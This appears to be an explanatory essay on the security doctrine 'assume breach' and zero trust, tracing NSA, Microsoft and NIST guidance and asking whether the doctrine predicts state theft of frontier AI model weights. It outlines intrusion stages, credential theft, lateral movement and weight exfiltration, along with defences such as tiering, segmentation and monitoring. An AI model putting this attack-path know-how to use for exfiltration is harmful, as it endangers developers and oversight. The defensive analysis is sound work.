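# "Assume breach" in security engineering, and whether it predicts the theft of AI model weights

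## What "assume breach" means and why it matters for AI model weights

"Assume breach" is the computer security rule that engineers should design and run a system as if an attacker were already inside. They still try to keep attackers out, but they do not make the safety of anything important depend on success. The US National Security Agency (NSA), which advises on the defence of government networks, tells defenders in *Embracing a Zero Trust Security Model* (2021) to work "with the assumption that an adversary already has presence within the environment". Microsoft calls the rule a mindset that guides investment, design and daily operations, and it treats applications, accounts and networks, including its own, as "insecure and already compromised". Both organisations had adopted the idea by 2016.

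The rule now bears on a dispute about whether foreign governments will steal the most advanced AI models. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026), published in the *Financial Times* on 4 December 2026, covers security reviews of two leading developers. People familiar with the matter placed both companies at or just below the level of protection that stops criminal gangs, and short of the levels meant to stop a state. Anthropic disputed the report's description of the assessments, and said that the research organisation RAND had made them without access to its internal systems. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists no confirmed, publicly documented case of such a model being stolen by a state as of December 2025. Anyone who holds that a state will take the weights is therefore making a prediction, and "assume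 breach" can look like expert support for it.

### The stages of an intrusion

The American research nonprofit MITRE maintains ATT&CK, a public catalogue of attackers' methods. It sorts the methods into fifteen groups by the attacker's immediate goal, from reconnaissance to the destruction of data. To see how the main goals fit together, suppose a foreign intelligence service wants a model that an AI company keeps on its own servers.

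An attack could start with a recruiter, who gets many attachments from strangers. The recruiter opens one that contains malicious code, and the code runs on their laptop. The attacker now has a foothold, meaning initial access to part of the system. The laptop holds no model and may have no direct route to one.

From there the attacker collects credentials, the passwords and digital tokens with which users prove their identity to other machines. These include session cookies, small files that a web browser stores to show that the user has already logged in. MITRE explains that an attacker who copies one can get past some multi-factor checks, such as a password plus a code from a phone, because the user has already completed the login.

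The next stage is lateral movement, in which the attacker moves from one compromised machine or account to others. Attackers often have to explore a network to find their target, and then pass through several systems and accounts to reach it. In the invented case, the attacker takes over an engineer's machine by writing to the engineer from the recruiter's real account, which the engineer has no reason to doubt. The attacker can then reach other machines with the engineer's ordinary remote-login tools. MITRE observes that legitimate credentials and built-in tools may be stealthier than the attacker's own software.

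An attacker with luck and patience can reach a machine that holds the target asset, the specific thing they want within the network, but may still be unable to read the file. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) points out that most uses of a model do not require full read access to its weights. A company can let staff and software query the model through an interface that makes the weights hard to copy.

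Exfiltration, the copying of data out of the defender's systems, comes last. According to MITRE's *Exfiltration* entry, attackers often compress and encrypt the data they have gathered. They then send it out through the channel they use to control the compromised machines, or through another one, sometimes limiting the size of each transmission. A memo can be sent in a moment, but model weights take much longer. RAND estimates that a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, and sending two terabytes over a connection of 100 megabits per second takes about 44 hours.

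Real operations do not always follow this order. A disloyal employee with legitimate access skips the early stages, and a thief who carries a storage device out of the building needs no network. But an attacker can succeed at one stage and fail at the next, and the defence in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025) depends on this. Setting aside physical theft and other side routes, it assumes that the adversary fully controls the server running the model and that a defender can still keep the weights from getting out.

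### Two meanings of "breach"

People use "breach" to mean either an intruder's entry or the theft of data that may follow. Microsoft uses it for entry. Once an adversary "has breached an environment", its defenders still have to find the evidence, work out how far the intruder has got, and then contain or evict them. *Overview of MITRE ATT&CK Tactic*, from the security vendor F5, uses the word for the theft, saying that attackers "finalize the breach" by getting the valuable data they have collected past the defences.

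"Breach" can mean that an attacker has gained access to a company's systems or that the attacker has stolen something from them. The difference is easy to miss because both usages are ordinary English. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no weight theft on public record, but it mentions other security breaches at leading AI companies, including an infiltration of Microsoft's email systems. A prediction that an AI company will suffer a breach might therefore come true when a recruiter opens a malicious attachment, or only when the weights are stolen, depending on which meaning is intended. Using "foothold" for the access and "exfiltration" for the theft avoids this ambiguity.

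### One stolen password, three approaches

Suppose an attacker has an employee's password and tries it from a laptop of their own.

Under perimeter security, the older design, a company concentrates on defending the outer boundary of its network and largely trusts whatever is inside. An employee's password is often all an attacker needs, because few machines inside the network require further authentication.

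Zero trust is a design that trusts no user, device or network location by default and checks every request for access. In the NSA's worked example, someone tries to log in with the correct password from an unknown laptop. The system considers the user and device together with other facts, such as the location, the time of day and the user's past behaviour, and checks them against the policy for the requested resource. Because the laptop is unknown, the system refuses access and logs the attempt for later analysis.

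Defenders who assume breach also plan for that check to fail. The NSA treats this as one of the guiding principles of zero trust. In a harder version of the example, the attacker has taken over the employee's own laptop, so both user and device pass the check. In a traditional network, the agency says, such an attacker maps the surroundings, gains higher privileges and moves on to "vast stores of data". Defenders who have planned for an intruder will already have divided the network into segments, limited each account to the data its role requires and set up monitoring for unusual behaviour. The recruiter's account can then open little besides recruiting files, and a request from it to the model servers stands out immediately. Measures that limit what an attacker can reach or do after gaining a foothold are called containment. The NSA concedes that "a level of compromise occurs" even with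 these measures.

Organisations also rehearse for a breach. Microsoft employs a full-time red team, a group authorised to attack its systems to test the defences. The defenders do not know when or how the attacks will come.

### What model weights are, and why a state might want them

A trained AI model is stored as a very large collection of numbers, called the model weights. During training, a program processes enormous quantities of text and other data and gradually adjusts these numbers to improve the model's outputs. Anyone who copies the trained weights can run the model if they have suitable computers.

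Training a model costs far more than running it. In 2024 RAND cited reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and put the cost of running such a model at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (about 750 words). Because the victim has already paid for the training, a thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of how the weights fit together, which the thief might infer from the weights themselves. According to *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights in the memory of AI chips, a competitor holding a stolen model could serve it to customers "at negligible marginal cost".

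Weights are also an unusually well-defined target. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) contrasts them with the techniques and know-how behind AI progress, which are scattered across code, documents, conversations and researchers' memories. A company can keep weights as a discrete file on a small number of secured servers. This helps the defender know what to guard, but it also makes the target clear to an attacker.

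A state probably wouldn't steal a model for profit. *Dave Banerjee's Shortform*, a forum post on possible motives, argues that a country such as Russia lacks the chips and economies of scale to undercut OpenAI by selling access to a stolen model, except possibly one that its developer had never released. Saving time is a more plausible motive. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that adversaries who stole weights could erase "potentially years of technological advantage". A state may also have military reasons. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models Is a National Security Priority* raises the possibility that China would target AI systems intended for American critical infrastructure or defence.

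Some evidence of demand is already public. *US Agencies Warn China Is Systematically Extracting Frontier AI Capabilities* (Townsend, 2026) reported that the NSA and two other US agencies said in September 2026 that AI companies based in China were distilling American frontier models. Distillation means training a different model on the outputs of the original, which doesn't require taking its weights. The warning is good evidence that Chinese companies want the capabilities, but weaker evidence that their government would mount a difficult operation to steal the weights, since distillation offers a rougher substitute without a break-in.

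A theft of model weights would be hard to notice and impossible to undo. A company can disable a stolen password by changing it, but stolen weights run on the thief's computers, where the developer can neither disable nor monitor them. Copying leaves the original file unchanged, so someone could steal and misuse weights "without anyone being aware", as SecurityWeek puts it. Many of a model's safeguards are in the weights themselves, and *AI Security Priorities* describes how an adversary could remove them and redistribute the model without them.

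RAND counted at least one case by 2024, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time had "irreversibly leaked". It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024. Both were leaks, not break-ins by a foreign state. Theft is not an issue for models whose developers publish the weights on purpose, and RAND sees no value in guarding individual copies of them.

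### The inference from "assume breach" to theft

The argument that the rule seems to support has three lines:

1. Security experts tell defenders to assume breach.
2. So security experts expect breach.
3. So a determined state will get the weights of a frontier AI model.

Few people would state the argument this bluntly. Line 1 is documented, and the rest depends on whether each "so" follows from what comes before it.

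A design assumption is a condition that engineers build a system to withstand, whether or not they expect it to occur. A forecast is a claim that an event will happen, or has a stated probability, within a stated time. Line 1 reports a design assumption, and line 2 attributes a forecast to experts. The experts' language makes it easy to move from one to the other. The NSA writes that the zero trust model "assumes that a breach is inevitable or has likely already occurred". Microsoft speaks of major security events "not as a matter of if, but when". Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2012 that "if somebody wants to get in, they're getting in", and O'Reilly's textbook chapter *Assume breach* treats that sentence as the core of the approach. These statements sound like more than an engineering convention, and anyone who disputes line 2 has to account for them.

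Line 2 is about some attacker gaining a foothold in some organisation, while line 3 is about a determined state completing an intrusion by stealing one closely guarded file. The Cipher Brief reasons along these lines when it discusses whether Chinese hackers have the means to steal unreleased models, citing their growing activity and their breaches of systems at Microsoft, the US State Department and American telecommunications companies. Those operations are evidence of skill and persistence, but how much they imply about model weights depends on how often attackers who get in also reach the specific thing they wanted and get it out.

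Line 3 also lacks a date. It could mean that a state will copy this year's best model within the year, or that some state will eventually copy some frontier model. A person could be nearly certain of the eventual theft and still think this year's best model probably won't be copied within the year.

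## How the NSA and Microsoft stated the doctrine, 2010 to 2016

Line 2 of the argument is a claim about what security experts expect, so it depends on what they meant by "assume breach". A sentence about breaches may be an instruction to designers about what to build for, a forecast of entry (someone will gain a foothold), or a forecast of loss (an attacker will get a particular asset). Only a forecast of loss would support the step to line 3. Many of the best-known sentences combine an instruction with a forecast.

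### An NSA official's speech in 2010

On 16 December 2010 Debora Plunkett, who headed the NSA directorate that protects national security information and networks, told a cybersecurity forum that the agency had to build its systems "on the assumption that adversaries will get in", according to Fox News, which carried the fuller of two press reports of the speech. WikiLeaks had recently begun publishing 250,000 American diplomatic cables, which she declined to discuss.

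In this sentence, Plunkett instructs builders to assume that adversaries will get in, without saying how likely she thought that was. Elsewhere in the speech she went further and predicted that the most sophisticated attackers would go undetected on the government's networks, which implies that they would get in. But she also spoke of components that an attacker might already have compromised, and her advice was to treat every component as unsafe and adjust, whether an intrusion was certain or only possible.

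Mike McConnell, who had directed the NSA in the 1990s and been director of national intelligence until 2009, went further at the same forum. He said that an outside inspection of major computer systems had found, in every system of consequence, an adversary able "to bleed all the information at will". Of the early statements, this comes closest to line 3, because intruders who can take everything from every important system can take any file they want.

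The claim is hard to assess because the press report does not identify the inspection, give the number of systems or define "penetrated". McConnell also had a commercial interest in the subject, since he then led the intelligence business of the consultancy Booz Allen Hamilton. Even if he was right about the networks of 2010, he was describing systems with little or no containment. Plunkett meant her instruction to change how people built such systems.

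John Pescatore, an analyst at the research firm Gartner, thought the speech contained little new. He told eWeek that the NSA had long distrusted any hardware or software it had not built itself and protected against tampering. Since the agency had to use commercial products, it could not trust its own environment either. He compared this with ordinary good practice in companies, which assume they will be compromised and then scan their systems and examine their networks "to see if you are". They need these checks because they don't know whether they have been compromised.

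### A phrase without a known author

Neither report quotes Plunkett using the words "assume breach", but the phrase was already in use. A corporate security manager who had spent years as a consultant wrote a blog called Assume Breach (2008). Its title came from conversations with mentors who had urged the profession to "assume the breach". In the May 2008 introduction, the blogger wrote, "Eventually, all defenses are breached," and then asked what defenders should do next. One answer was to encrypt traffic inside the company before worrying about traffic on the internet, because an intruder on the internal network would be well placed to read confidential data in bulk as it moved between servers.

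The blogger did not name the mentors, and there seems to be no record of who coined the phrase. Microsoft dates its "Assume Breach" strategy to 2009, a year before Plunkett spoke. In April 2013 the security writer Adam Shostack wrote in *The Breach Trilogy* (Shostack + Friends) that people had been hearing the advice "for several years". A bookseller's description of a 2013 O'Reilly title traces the idea to government circles, under the name "Assumption of Breach". Practitioners were probably using the phrase among themselves before any large institution published a document about it.

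### Hayden's forecasts of entry

In 2012, Michael Hayden predicted without qualification that anyone who wants to get in is getting in. According to O'Reilly's textbook, he immediately told his listeners, "Alright, good. Accept that." He wanted them to stop arguing about whether entry was possible and start planning for it.

Hayden put the point more strongly in October 2013, in a keynote to retailers at an event run by the software company SAP. Klobucher (2013), in *Balancing Danger and Opportunity in the New World of Cyber Domain*, reported him as saying: "If you have anything of value, you have been penetrated." He was claiming that intruders had got in, not that they had taken the valuable thing, though a listener could easily have assumed both. Taken literally, the claim covers every company with anything worth stealing, and he almost certainly had not checked them all. It is good evidence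 that a well-informed former official thought intrusions were nearly universal, but it does not show how often intruders reach what they came for.

### The NSA's 2014 guide to working on a compromised network

The NSA's *Operating on a Compromised Network*, published in July 2014, gives instructions for people who must keep using a network they can no longer trust. It addresses defenders who have already done their best to find and remove every known infection, and advises them to still treat the network as compromised "because of what is not known". A team that has removed everything it found cannot show that nothing remains, and it may act on that doubt even if it thinks a hidden intruder fairly unlikely.

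The guide lists 33 measures and marks each as standard practice, as a step for compromised networks, or as both. More than half are standard practice only, including limits on direct communication between workstations, which hinder lateral movement. Twelve are only for networks that the owner considers compromised, and these are often disruptive, such as moving sensitive conversations to phones or fax machines on a separate network. In 2014, the NSA therefore reserved some of the more disruptive measures for cases where there was particular reason for suspicion, and did not ask every organisation to act at all times as though an intruder were present.

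One of those twelve measures directly concerns the theft of a chosen file. The NSA tells owners to identify critical assets, such as source code, and move them off the compromised network, preferably to a physically separate one. This advice makes sense only if a network can be compromised without the asset being stolen. The agency also says that some equipment must be trustworthy even while the rest is not, and that owners should repair or replace that equipment first. It advises them to rebuild machines away from the live network and to avoid restoring them from backups, which may carry the infection.

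Source code, like model weights, is valuable partly because others don't have it. However, the remedy only partly works for weights. An AI company can keep a spare copy on an isolated machine, but the copies it uses to answer customers' questions have to run on servers that customers can reach, at least indirectly.

### Microsoft's war games

In a 2013 talk in Sydney, John Walton, a security manager for Microsoft's Office 365, described how his team practised the rule. According to iTnews' *How Microsoft uses wargames to fight attackers*, he had been spending most of his money on preventing breaches and realised he needed to think about responding to them. His staff began with a tabletop exercise, in which people from across the business talked through possible attacks. They then set a red team of attackers against a blue team of defenders inside Microsoft's systems.

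The red team looks for a way in, exploits it, plants backdoors (hidden means of returning) and gathers as many passwords as it can. It uses the passwords to move around the organisation towards what Walton called "the secrets". It also practises exfiltration, taking Microsoft's internal data and fake data but no customer data. When the blue team spots an intruder, it does not know whether this is a colleague or a real attacker, so it treats each case as real until it can tell. If the blue team fails to notice the red team within a set period, the red team deliberately sets off a response so that the blue team can still practise the later steps.

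Walton measured both teams by time. The red team's measure was the "mean time to pwnage", from hacker slang for taking control of something. The blue team tried to reduce the mean time to detection and the mean time to recovery. Walton wanted recovery within hours or days, and counted months or years as failure. He warned that attackers notice when defenders begin to respond and may then entrench themselves further.

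These measures treat an intrusion as a race. If an attacker needs ten days to get from the first machine to the secrets, defenders who take three days to notice and two more to shut the attacker out will protect them. Defenders who take twelve days to notice will be too late. Walton said the goal was to slow attackers down and speed up the response, which makes sense only if defenders can still prevent the theft after an attacker gets in.

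In *The world of security defenders verses attackers, hackers and lions*, a post from around the end of 2014, Kipling, a forensic specialist at Microsoft, cites estimates that an attacker takes 24 to 48 hours on average to go from choosing an organisation to achieving the objective. Kipling puts the average time to detection in Microsoft's own data at 229 days, more than a hundred times as long. On those figures, attackers usually succeeded before anyone detected them, and a forecast of loss would probably have been right for a typical victim.

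But an average time to detection can include only intrusions that somebody eventually detected. Kipling also found the ability to detect attackers "startlingly low" among many of the team's customers, and some had let the relevant logs be overwritten. The figures come from organisations that had not prepared for an intruder, so they are weaker evidence about a small set of servers under constant watch.

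Walton also predicted that attackers would get in. He expected breaches to be "a part of life going forward" for his own business and others. According to the report, he also called an attack inevitable, which is a weaker claim because a company can be attacked every day without anyone getting in. When he said his team was assuming breach and so was "not trying to prevent it", he was describing the purpose of the exercises. Microsoft's general documentation calls prevention a critical part of any organisation's operations.

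### The 2014 paper on stolen credentials

*Mitigating Pass-the-Hash and Other Credential Theft, version 2* (Jungles, Simos and colleagues, 2014) is Microsoft's fullest engineering treatment of "assume breach", though it covers only one family of attacks. Windows can store a scrambled form of a password, called a hash, and in some circumstances accepts the hash in place of the password. An attacker who controls one computer can copy the hashes stored there and use them to log in to other machines without learning the passwords.

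The authors complain that most threat modelling, in which designers work out how an attacker might harm a system, stops when the attacker gains administrative access, "in effect declaring 'game over.'" But the organisation still has to do business, respond to the attack and recover from it. They are criticising the same leap that separates line 2 from line 3. People who assume that an attacker's entry settles the outcome have no reason to plan for what follows.

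Jungles and colleagues plan for a breach by drawing the network as an attacker would see it. Once inside, the attacker asks which assets are worth having, who has access to them, and where those people's credentials can be found. The answers form an attack graph, which links each computer to the accounts whose credentials are exposed on it, and each account to the computers it can log in to. Each stolen credential lets the attacker reach more of the graph, and the attacker keeps stealing credentials until they can reach the target.

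Suppose a help-desk technician once logged in to the recruiter's laptop from the earlier example to repair it, and left credentials in its memory. The technician's account can administer every laptop in the company, including one that a server administrator recently logged in to. The attacker, who got into the recruiter's laptop through a malicious attachment, takes the technician's credentials, uses them to reach the second laptop, and takes the server administrator's credentials there. The attacker can then log in to a server that the recruiter never had permission to use.

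The paper's tier model is designed to cut such paths. It puts the accounts and machines that control the whole network in tier 0, servers and their administrators in tier 1, and ordinary workstations and their administrators in tier 2. An account that controls one tier may not log in to a machine in a less privileged tier, apart from a few exceptions that do not expose its credentials. Someone with duties in two tiers gets two accounts with different passwords. Under these rules, the server administrator could not have used the powerful account to log in to the second laptop, so the attacker could not have stolen its credentials there. The paper compares the principle to the compartments in a ship, which keep one leak from sinking it.

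The tier model belongs to a plan with five stages:

1. Identify the high-value assets. Defenders start with whatever controls the network as a whole, then list the systems that hold the most important information and the accounts that can open them.
2. Protect them against known and unknown threats. Besides separating the tiers, administrators do their sensitive work on dedicated machines, away from email and web browsing.
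3. Detect attacks. It is easier to catch the use of stolen credentials than the theft, because the evidence of the theft is on a machine that the attacker controls. Warning signs include an account in use while its owner is on holiday, or several unrelated powerful accounts in use from one computer.
4. Respond to suspicious activity. Investigators trace how far the attacker has got, and may delay eviction in order to learn what the attacker is after.
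5. Recover. Defenders regain control of accounts and machines, which can take months in a large organisation. New passwords alone may not help, since malware left on a computer can capture them as well.

The fifth stage has no equivalent for a stolen file, so a company applying this plan to its model weights would have to stop the thief in the first four.

Jungles and colleagues write that even in a very restricted environment, a determined adversary might find a weak link, and containment may then depend on several layers of further obstacles. They are more hopeful about organisations that carry out the whole programme, where attackers may meet too many barriers and set off alarms. Their strongest warning about assets concerns domain controllers, the servers that manage logins across a Windows network. An attacker who takes these over controls the entire organisation and puts all its assets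 at risk, including intellectual property. In the paper's illustration, such an attack unfolds within 48 hours.

This is close to a forecast of loss, but it applies only if the attacker captures the domain controllers. For model weights, much would depend on whether the servers that hold them use the same controllers as the recruiter's laptop. If they do, an attacker who captures the office network probably has a route to the weights as well. Separate controllers would force the attacker to begin another intrusion.

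### The red-teaming paper of November 2014

On 11 November 2014 Microsoft announced *Red Teaming* (2014), a white paper on the practice that Walton had described. The paper presented simulated attacks as a way to test breach detection and to measure the company's readiness and the impact of a real attack. It said that Microsoft had used these practices for many years and that most customers were unaware of them.

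According to Microsoft's current documentation, the red team attacks the live systems behind Azure and Microsoft 365. Its tasks include breaking through the barriers that separate one customer's data from another's. An automated tool also repeats a range of known attacks on a regular schedule, which gives the defenders signals to check their monitoring against. After each successful red-team breach, the red team and the defenders tell each other everything they did and saw.

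Microsoft says it adopted the strategy after seeing many organisations across the industry suffer breaches despite all their attempts at prevention, and that no breach of its own corporate or cloud services prompted the decision. Breaches at similar organisations are a reasonable basis for expecting an intruder to get in, but a count of them is a poor basis for forecasting the loss of a particular asset, because it includes both organisations that lost their most valuable secrets and those that lost very little.

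### Forecasts and possibilities from the same authors

The writers who made the boldest forecasts also used much more cautious language, sometimes within a page or two.

| Source | Wording that favours a forecast | What it would forecast | Wording that does not |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plunkett, in Fox News | "are going to go unnoticed on our networks" | Entry, without detection | "might have already been violated" |
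| Jungles and colleagues | "intrusions that will inevitably occur" | Entry | "assume this perimeter can be breached" |
| Kipling | "no preventative measure can ever be completely successful" | Entry, at some time | "doesn't necessarily mean that the organisation is in fact compromised" |
| Microsoft | "not as a matter of if, but when" | A "major security event" of some kind | "in the event of a breach" |

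The left-hand wording is too frequent and too plain to dismiss as a figure of speech. Line 2 is therefore largely right if "breach" means entry, because these experts did expect attackers to get into organisations, and often into their own. But none of them gave a date or a probability, so "when" could mean after a long wait. Microsoft's "major security event" is vague enough to include the loss of something important, but the other three forecasts cover only the intruder's entry. Jungles and colleagues use "inevitably" in a sentence that offers to help organisations limit the impact of intrusions, so they presumably did not think the impact was inevitable too.

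Two posts by Tom Shinder, a program manager on Microsoft's Azure security team, show how the two kinds of wording fit together. In *Updated Microsoft Cloud Red Team White Paper*, posted in February 2016, Shinder (2016) started from "the possibility" that a reader's systems could be breached without the reader's knowledge, and argued that the reader might do well to spend more on detecting and responding to breaches of high-value assets. He did not claim that such a breach had happened or that it probably would.

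*Lessons Learned*, an undated post by Shinder, states the reasoning more explicitly. It says that Microsoft does all it can to prevent breaches, but "it's possible that they will occur and therefore we need to assume" that one is present or imminent. As a forecast, this is a mistake, because the possibility of a breach doesn't imply that one is about to happen. As a design rule it is sensible, just as a builder can install fire doors because a fire is possible without believing that the building will burn. Microsoft (2019) wrote that it assumes breach "despite the confidence we have in the defensive protections", which would be odd if the assumption were a prediction that those protections will fail.

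Shinder also says that defenders who assume breach can limit an attacker's lateral movement and contain the breach "before the attacker can do damage or steal data". He thus places the theft after the breach and expects that good preparation can sometimes prevent it.

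## How zero-trust guidance states it, 2020 to 2026

Shinder argued that defenders should assume a breach so that they can stop the theft that might follow. This reasoning became US government policy between 2020 and 2022 as part of zero trust. The official documents contain the plainest statement yet that a breach is inevitable, and they explain in more detail than Microsoft's papers how a system can deny access to an intruder who is already inside.

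### Zero trust before 2020

The idea of zero trust predates the term, which John Kindervag, an analyst at the research firm Forrester, coined in 2010. *Zero Trust Architecture* (Rose, Borchert and colleagues, 2020) traces the idea to a US Defense Department design called "black core", which moved security from the edge of the network to individual transactions. In 2004 the Jericho Forum, an association of corporate security managers, publicised a similar idea as "de-perimeterization". Its members argued that a machine's location on the network was a poor reason to trust it, and that a single fixed defence could not protect a large network. In the early 2010s Google began building BeyondCorp, a system along these lines that let its staff work from any network without first joining a trusted internal one.

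When the White House adopted zero trust in 2021, Forrester analysts allowed themselves "a bit of a victory lap" in *Biden Executive Order Bets Big On Zero Trust*, after more than a decade of promoting the idea. By then "assume breach" had become part of the definition. Fortune (2021) quoted another Forrester analyst, Steve Turner, describing zero trust as a framework built around "never trust, always verify" and "assuming breach".

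Rose and colleagues argue for abandoning perimeter security partly because attackers can move freely once inside the boundary. They also point out that many organisations no longer have a clear boundary, because staff work remotely and data sits on cloud providers' servers. A company could therefore adopt zero trust because half its staff work from home, regardless of how likely it thinks a breach is.

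### What NIST asks designers to assume

*Zero Trust Architecture*, published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines zero trust as a set of ideas for making accurate access decisions "in the face of a network viewed as compromised". Each decision should grant least privilege, meaning the minimum access that the task requires. A designer can view a network as compromised without having found an intruder, or even thinking one is likely.

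Rose and colleagues state the same rule without using the phrase "assume breach". They write that zero-trust models "assume that an attacker is present in the environment", and that machines should always act as if one is. A company should therefore trust its own network no more than anyone else's, which means authenticating every connection and encrypting all traffic.

Another assumption concerns staff who work away from the office, whose devices "should assume that all traffic is being monitored and potentially modified". This is useful because users can't tell which networks are safe, and encryption protects them on all of them. It does not require believing that an attacker is reading and altering the traffic on every hotel and café network. The assumption about an attacker on the company's network appears in the same list and serves the same purpose.

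Rose and colleagues also describe a zero-trust architecture as one "designed to prevent data breaches and limit internal lateral movement". Aiming to prevent data breaches while assuming an attacker is present makes sense only if an attacker's presence does not always lead to a data breach.

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has eight zero-trust principles, which tell organisations to trust no network, including their own, and to authenticate and authorise requests everywhere. This is again advice about what to rely on, with no estimate of how often attackers get in.

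### How the system decides on a request

Suppose the recruiter from the earlier examples wants to open a database of job applicants. In one common arrangement that Rose and colleagues describe, the request goes through six steps:

1. A program on the recruiter's laptop intercepts the request and sends it to the policy administrator, the component that opens and closes connections.
2. The policy administrator passes it to the policy engine, which makes the decision. The engine collects evidence about the user, such as the account, the method of login and past behaviour, and about the laptop, such as its software and whether it has the latest security updates. It may also consider the time, the location and reports of current attacks.
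3. The engine compares this evidence with the policy for the database. Some engines require the request to meet every condition on a list. Others add up a weighted score and compare it with a threshold set for that resource.
4. If the engine approves, the policy administrator instructs the enforcement point, a gate in front of the database, to accept a connection from this laptop for this session. Approval for the database does not open anything else.
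5. The engine logs the request and its decision, so that analysts can look for suspicious patterns later.
6. The system goes on checking during the session. It can ask the recruiter to log in again, or cut the connection after a security alert.

An attacker who copies the recruiter's session cookie and uses it from another machine might get past a login page, but should fail the device check. An attacker who works from the recruiter's own laptop is harder to catch, because the evidence about both user and device is genuine and the system has to detect a change in behaviour instead.

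A policy engine that judges each request separately may miss an attacker who stays within the user's normal permissions. An engine that also considers the user's recent history is more likely to catch one. Rose and colleagues give the example of a personnel officer who usually opens 20 to 30 employee records a day. If the account suddenly requests more than 100, or starts making requests at night, the engine can raise an alert. They also warn that too many extra checks on ordinary behaviour will make the system hard to use.

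The position of the gate also matters. Rose and colleagues compare it to an airport checkpoint, where passengers who get through can move around the departure area and everyone there counts as trusted. The aim of zero trust is to make this trusted area as small as possible by moving the checkpoint closer to the thing it protects. Older systems may not allow this, so an organisation may have to put one gate in front of a whole data centre, and that gate might be unable to protect each resource individually. An AI company that protected its weights this way would be relying on a smaller perimeter, and an attacker who got into any server behind the gate might have a route to the rest.

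### The NSA's three examples

In its February 2021 paper the NSA compares what an attacker could do in a traditional network and in a mature zero-trust one.

**Stolen credentials.** In this case, described earlier, the attacker has the correct password but uses an unknown laptop. The attacker may be working remotely, or may have brought a rogue device into range of the office wireless network. Either way, the attacker gains no access, and the defenders get a record of the attempt. The NSA adds that strong multi-factor authentication can make the password harder to steal.

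When a device is compromised or an employee is dishonest, the attacker can pass as both the user and the device, and so can open whatever that user may open. Segmentation keeps the attacker from freely mapping the whole network and moving through it. In a mature system, encryption and digital rights management, which controls what people can do with a file after opening it, may limit the damage further. The NSA also expects defenders to detect the attack and respond much sooner.

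How much the attacker gets in this example depends on whose device it is. The recruiter's laptop would give access to the recruiting files, while a laptop belonging to one of the few engineers with permission to copy the weights might give access to the weights. Rose and colleagues likewise acknowledge that an attacker with a personnel officer's credentials and laptop may still be able to open the employee database. They expect attackers to respond to zero trust by targeting accounts with access to what they want. Zero trust would thus force a state to compromise particular people at an AI company, whereas a perimeter network might have let it start with almost anyone. That is harder, but intelligence services are used to picking out individuals.

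In a supply-chain attack, an attacker hides malicious code in a popular network device or application, and the victim installs it while following good practice. In a traditional network, the product is fully trusted because it is inside the boundary. With zero trust, the attacker's code still runs inside the organisation, and the product may keep downloading malicious updates that carry a valid signature. But the defenders have limited what the product can reach, and the network refuses unapproved connections. According to the NSA, any attempt by the code to contact the attacker's servers "would likely be blocked", and monitoring could detect attempts at lateral movement.

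The attacker has a foothold in the second and third examples, and the NSA expects the defenders to limit the damage in both. None of the three examples has the attacker taking over the system that makes access decisions, but Rose and colleagues do consider this possibility. A compromised policy administrator could approve connections that the rules forbid, and an employee who can edit the rules could change them without permission. Even reading the rules would help an attacker, since they show which accounts can open the desired files. A capable state would have good reason to look for a way into these components, so the NSA's examples probably show zero trust at its best.

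### "Inevitable", but limited

The NSA writes that the zero-trust model "assumes" a breach "is inevitable or has likely already occurred". The sentence continues, "so it constantly limits access to only what is needed", and adds that the model looks for malicious activity. "Breach" here has to mean entry, because limiting access to the data would be pointless if the word meant the data had been lost. The word "assumes" also makes the statement a design assumption on its face.

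But the same NSA paper states as fact that attackers "penetrate network perimeter defenses with regularity", and that some have used their access to harm national and economic security. This supports line 2 of the argument if "breach" means entry. It also gives limited support to line 3, because the NSA thought that an intruder in a typical traditional network could take large amounts of data. An AI company that kept its weights on such a network would have little reason to expect them to be safe from a determined intruder. So far as the NSA forecast loss, it did so for networks without the measures it recommended.

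President Biden's Executive Order 14028, *Improving the Nation's Cybersecurity* (Federal Register, 2021), began moving federal agencies toward zero trust on 12 May 2021. According to a summary by the security vendor StrongDM, the order defines zero trust as an approach that "assumes that a breach has happened or will happen", gives users only as much access as their jobs require, and monitors continuously for suspicious activity. Judging by this summary, the definition closely follows the NSA's paper of three months earlier, including the refusal to trust any "element, node, or service". The order therefore probably repeats the NSA's judgement that a breach is inevitable and should not be counted as a second, independent opinion.

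### What the White House required of agencies

The order left the details to a later memorandum, *Moving the U.S. Government Toward Zero Trust Cybersecurity Principles* (Young, 2022), which set specific goals for agencies to meet by the end of the 2024 fiscal year. Shalanda Young was then acting director of the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which oversees federal agencies for the White House.

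The goals fall under five headings:

- **Identity.** Staff use centrally managed accounts and a login method that resists phishing, in which attackers trick people into giving up their credentials. Systems must also consider at least one fact about the device before granting access.
- **Devices.** The government keeps a complete inventory of its devices and can detect and respond to incidents on them.
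- **Networks.** Agencies encrypt web traffic and the lookups that turn website names into addresses, including inside their own networks. They also begin to split their networks into isolated parts.
- **Applications.** Agencies treat every application as if it were exposed to the internet, test it rigorously and welcome outside reports of flaws.
- **Data.** Agencies sort data by how much protection it needs and monitor access to the sensitive parts.

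The rules on logins are the strictest. Many organisations send a code to an employee's phone as a second check. A fake login page can trick the employee into typing in the code, which the attacker then uses on the real page, and attackers can automate this cheaply. Young told agencies to stop accepting these codes, or approvals by phone notification, from their staff for routine access. Staff would instead use methods such as government smart cards, which give a fake site nothing it can use. Young also warned that account recovery could become a way around the normal login, and suggested safeguards such as checking the person's identity face to face or over live video.

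Much of the purpose of these rules is to keep attackers out. Young wrote that attackers can hijack staff accounts and get a foothold if an agency lacks a secure way of managing its users' identities, and the memorandum tries to ensure that agencies have one. Strong logins also help after entry, since an intruder has to pass the check again at each application. But if the government had thought that attackers would get in whatever it did, it would have had less reason to make preventing phishing such a priority.

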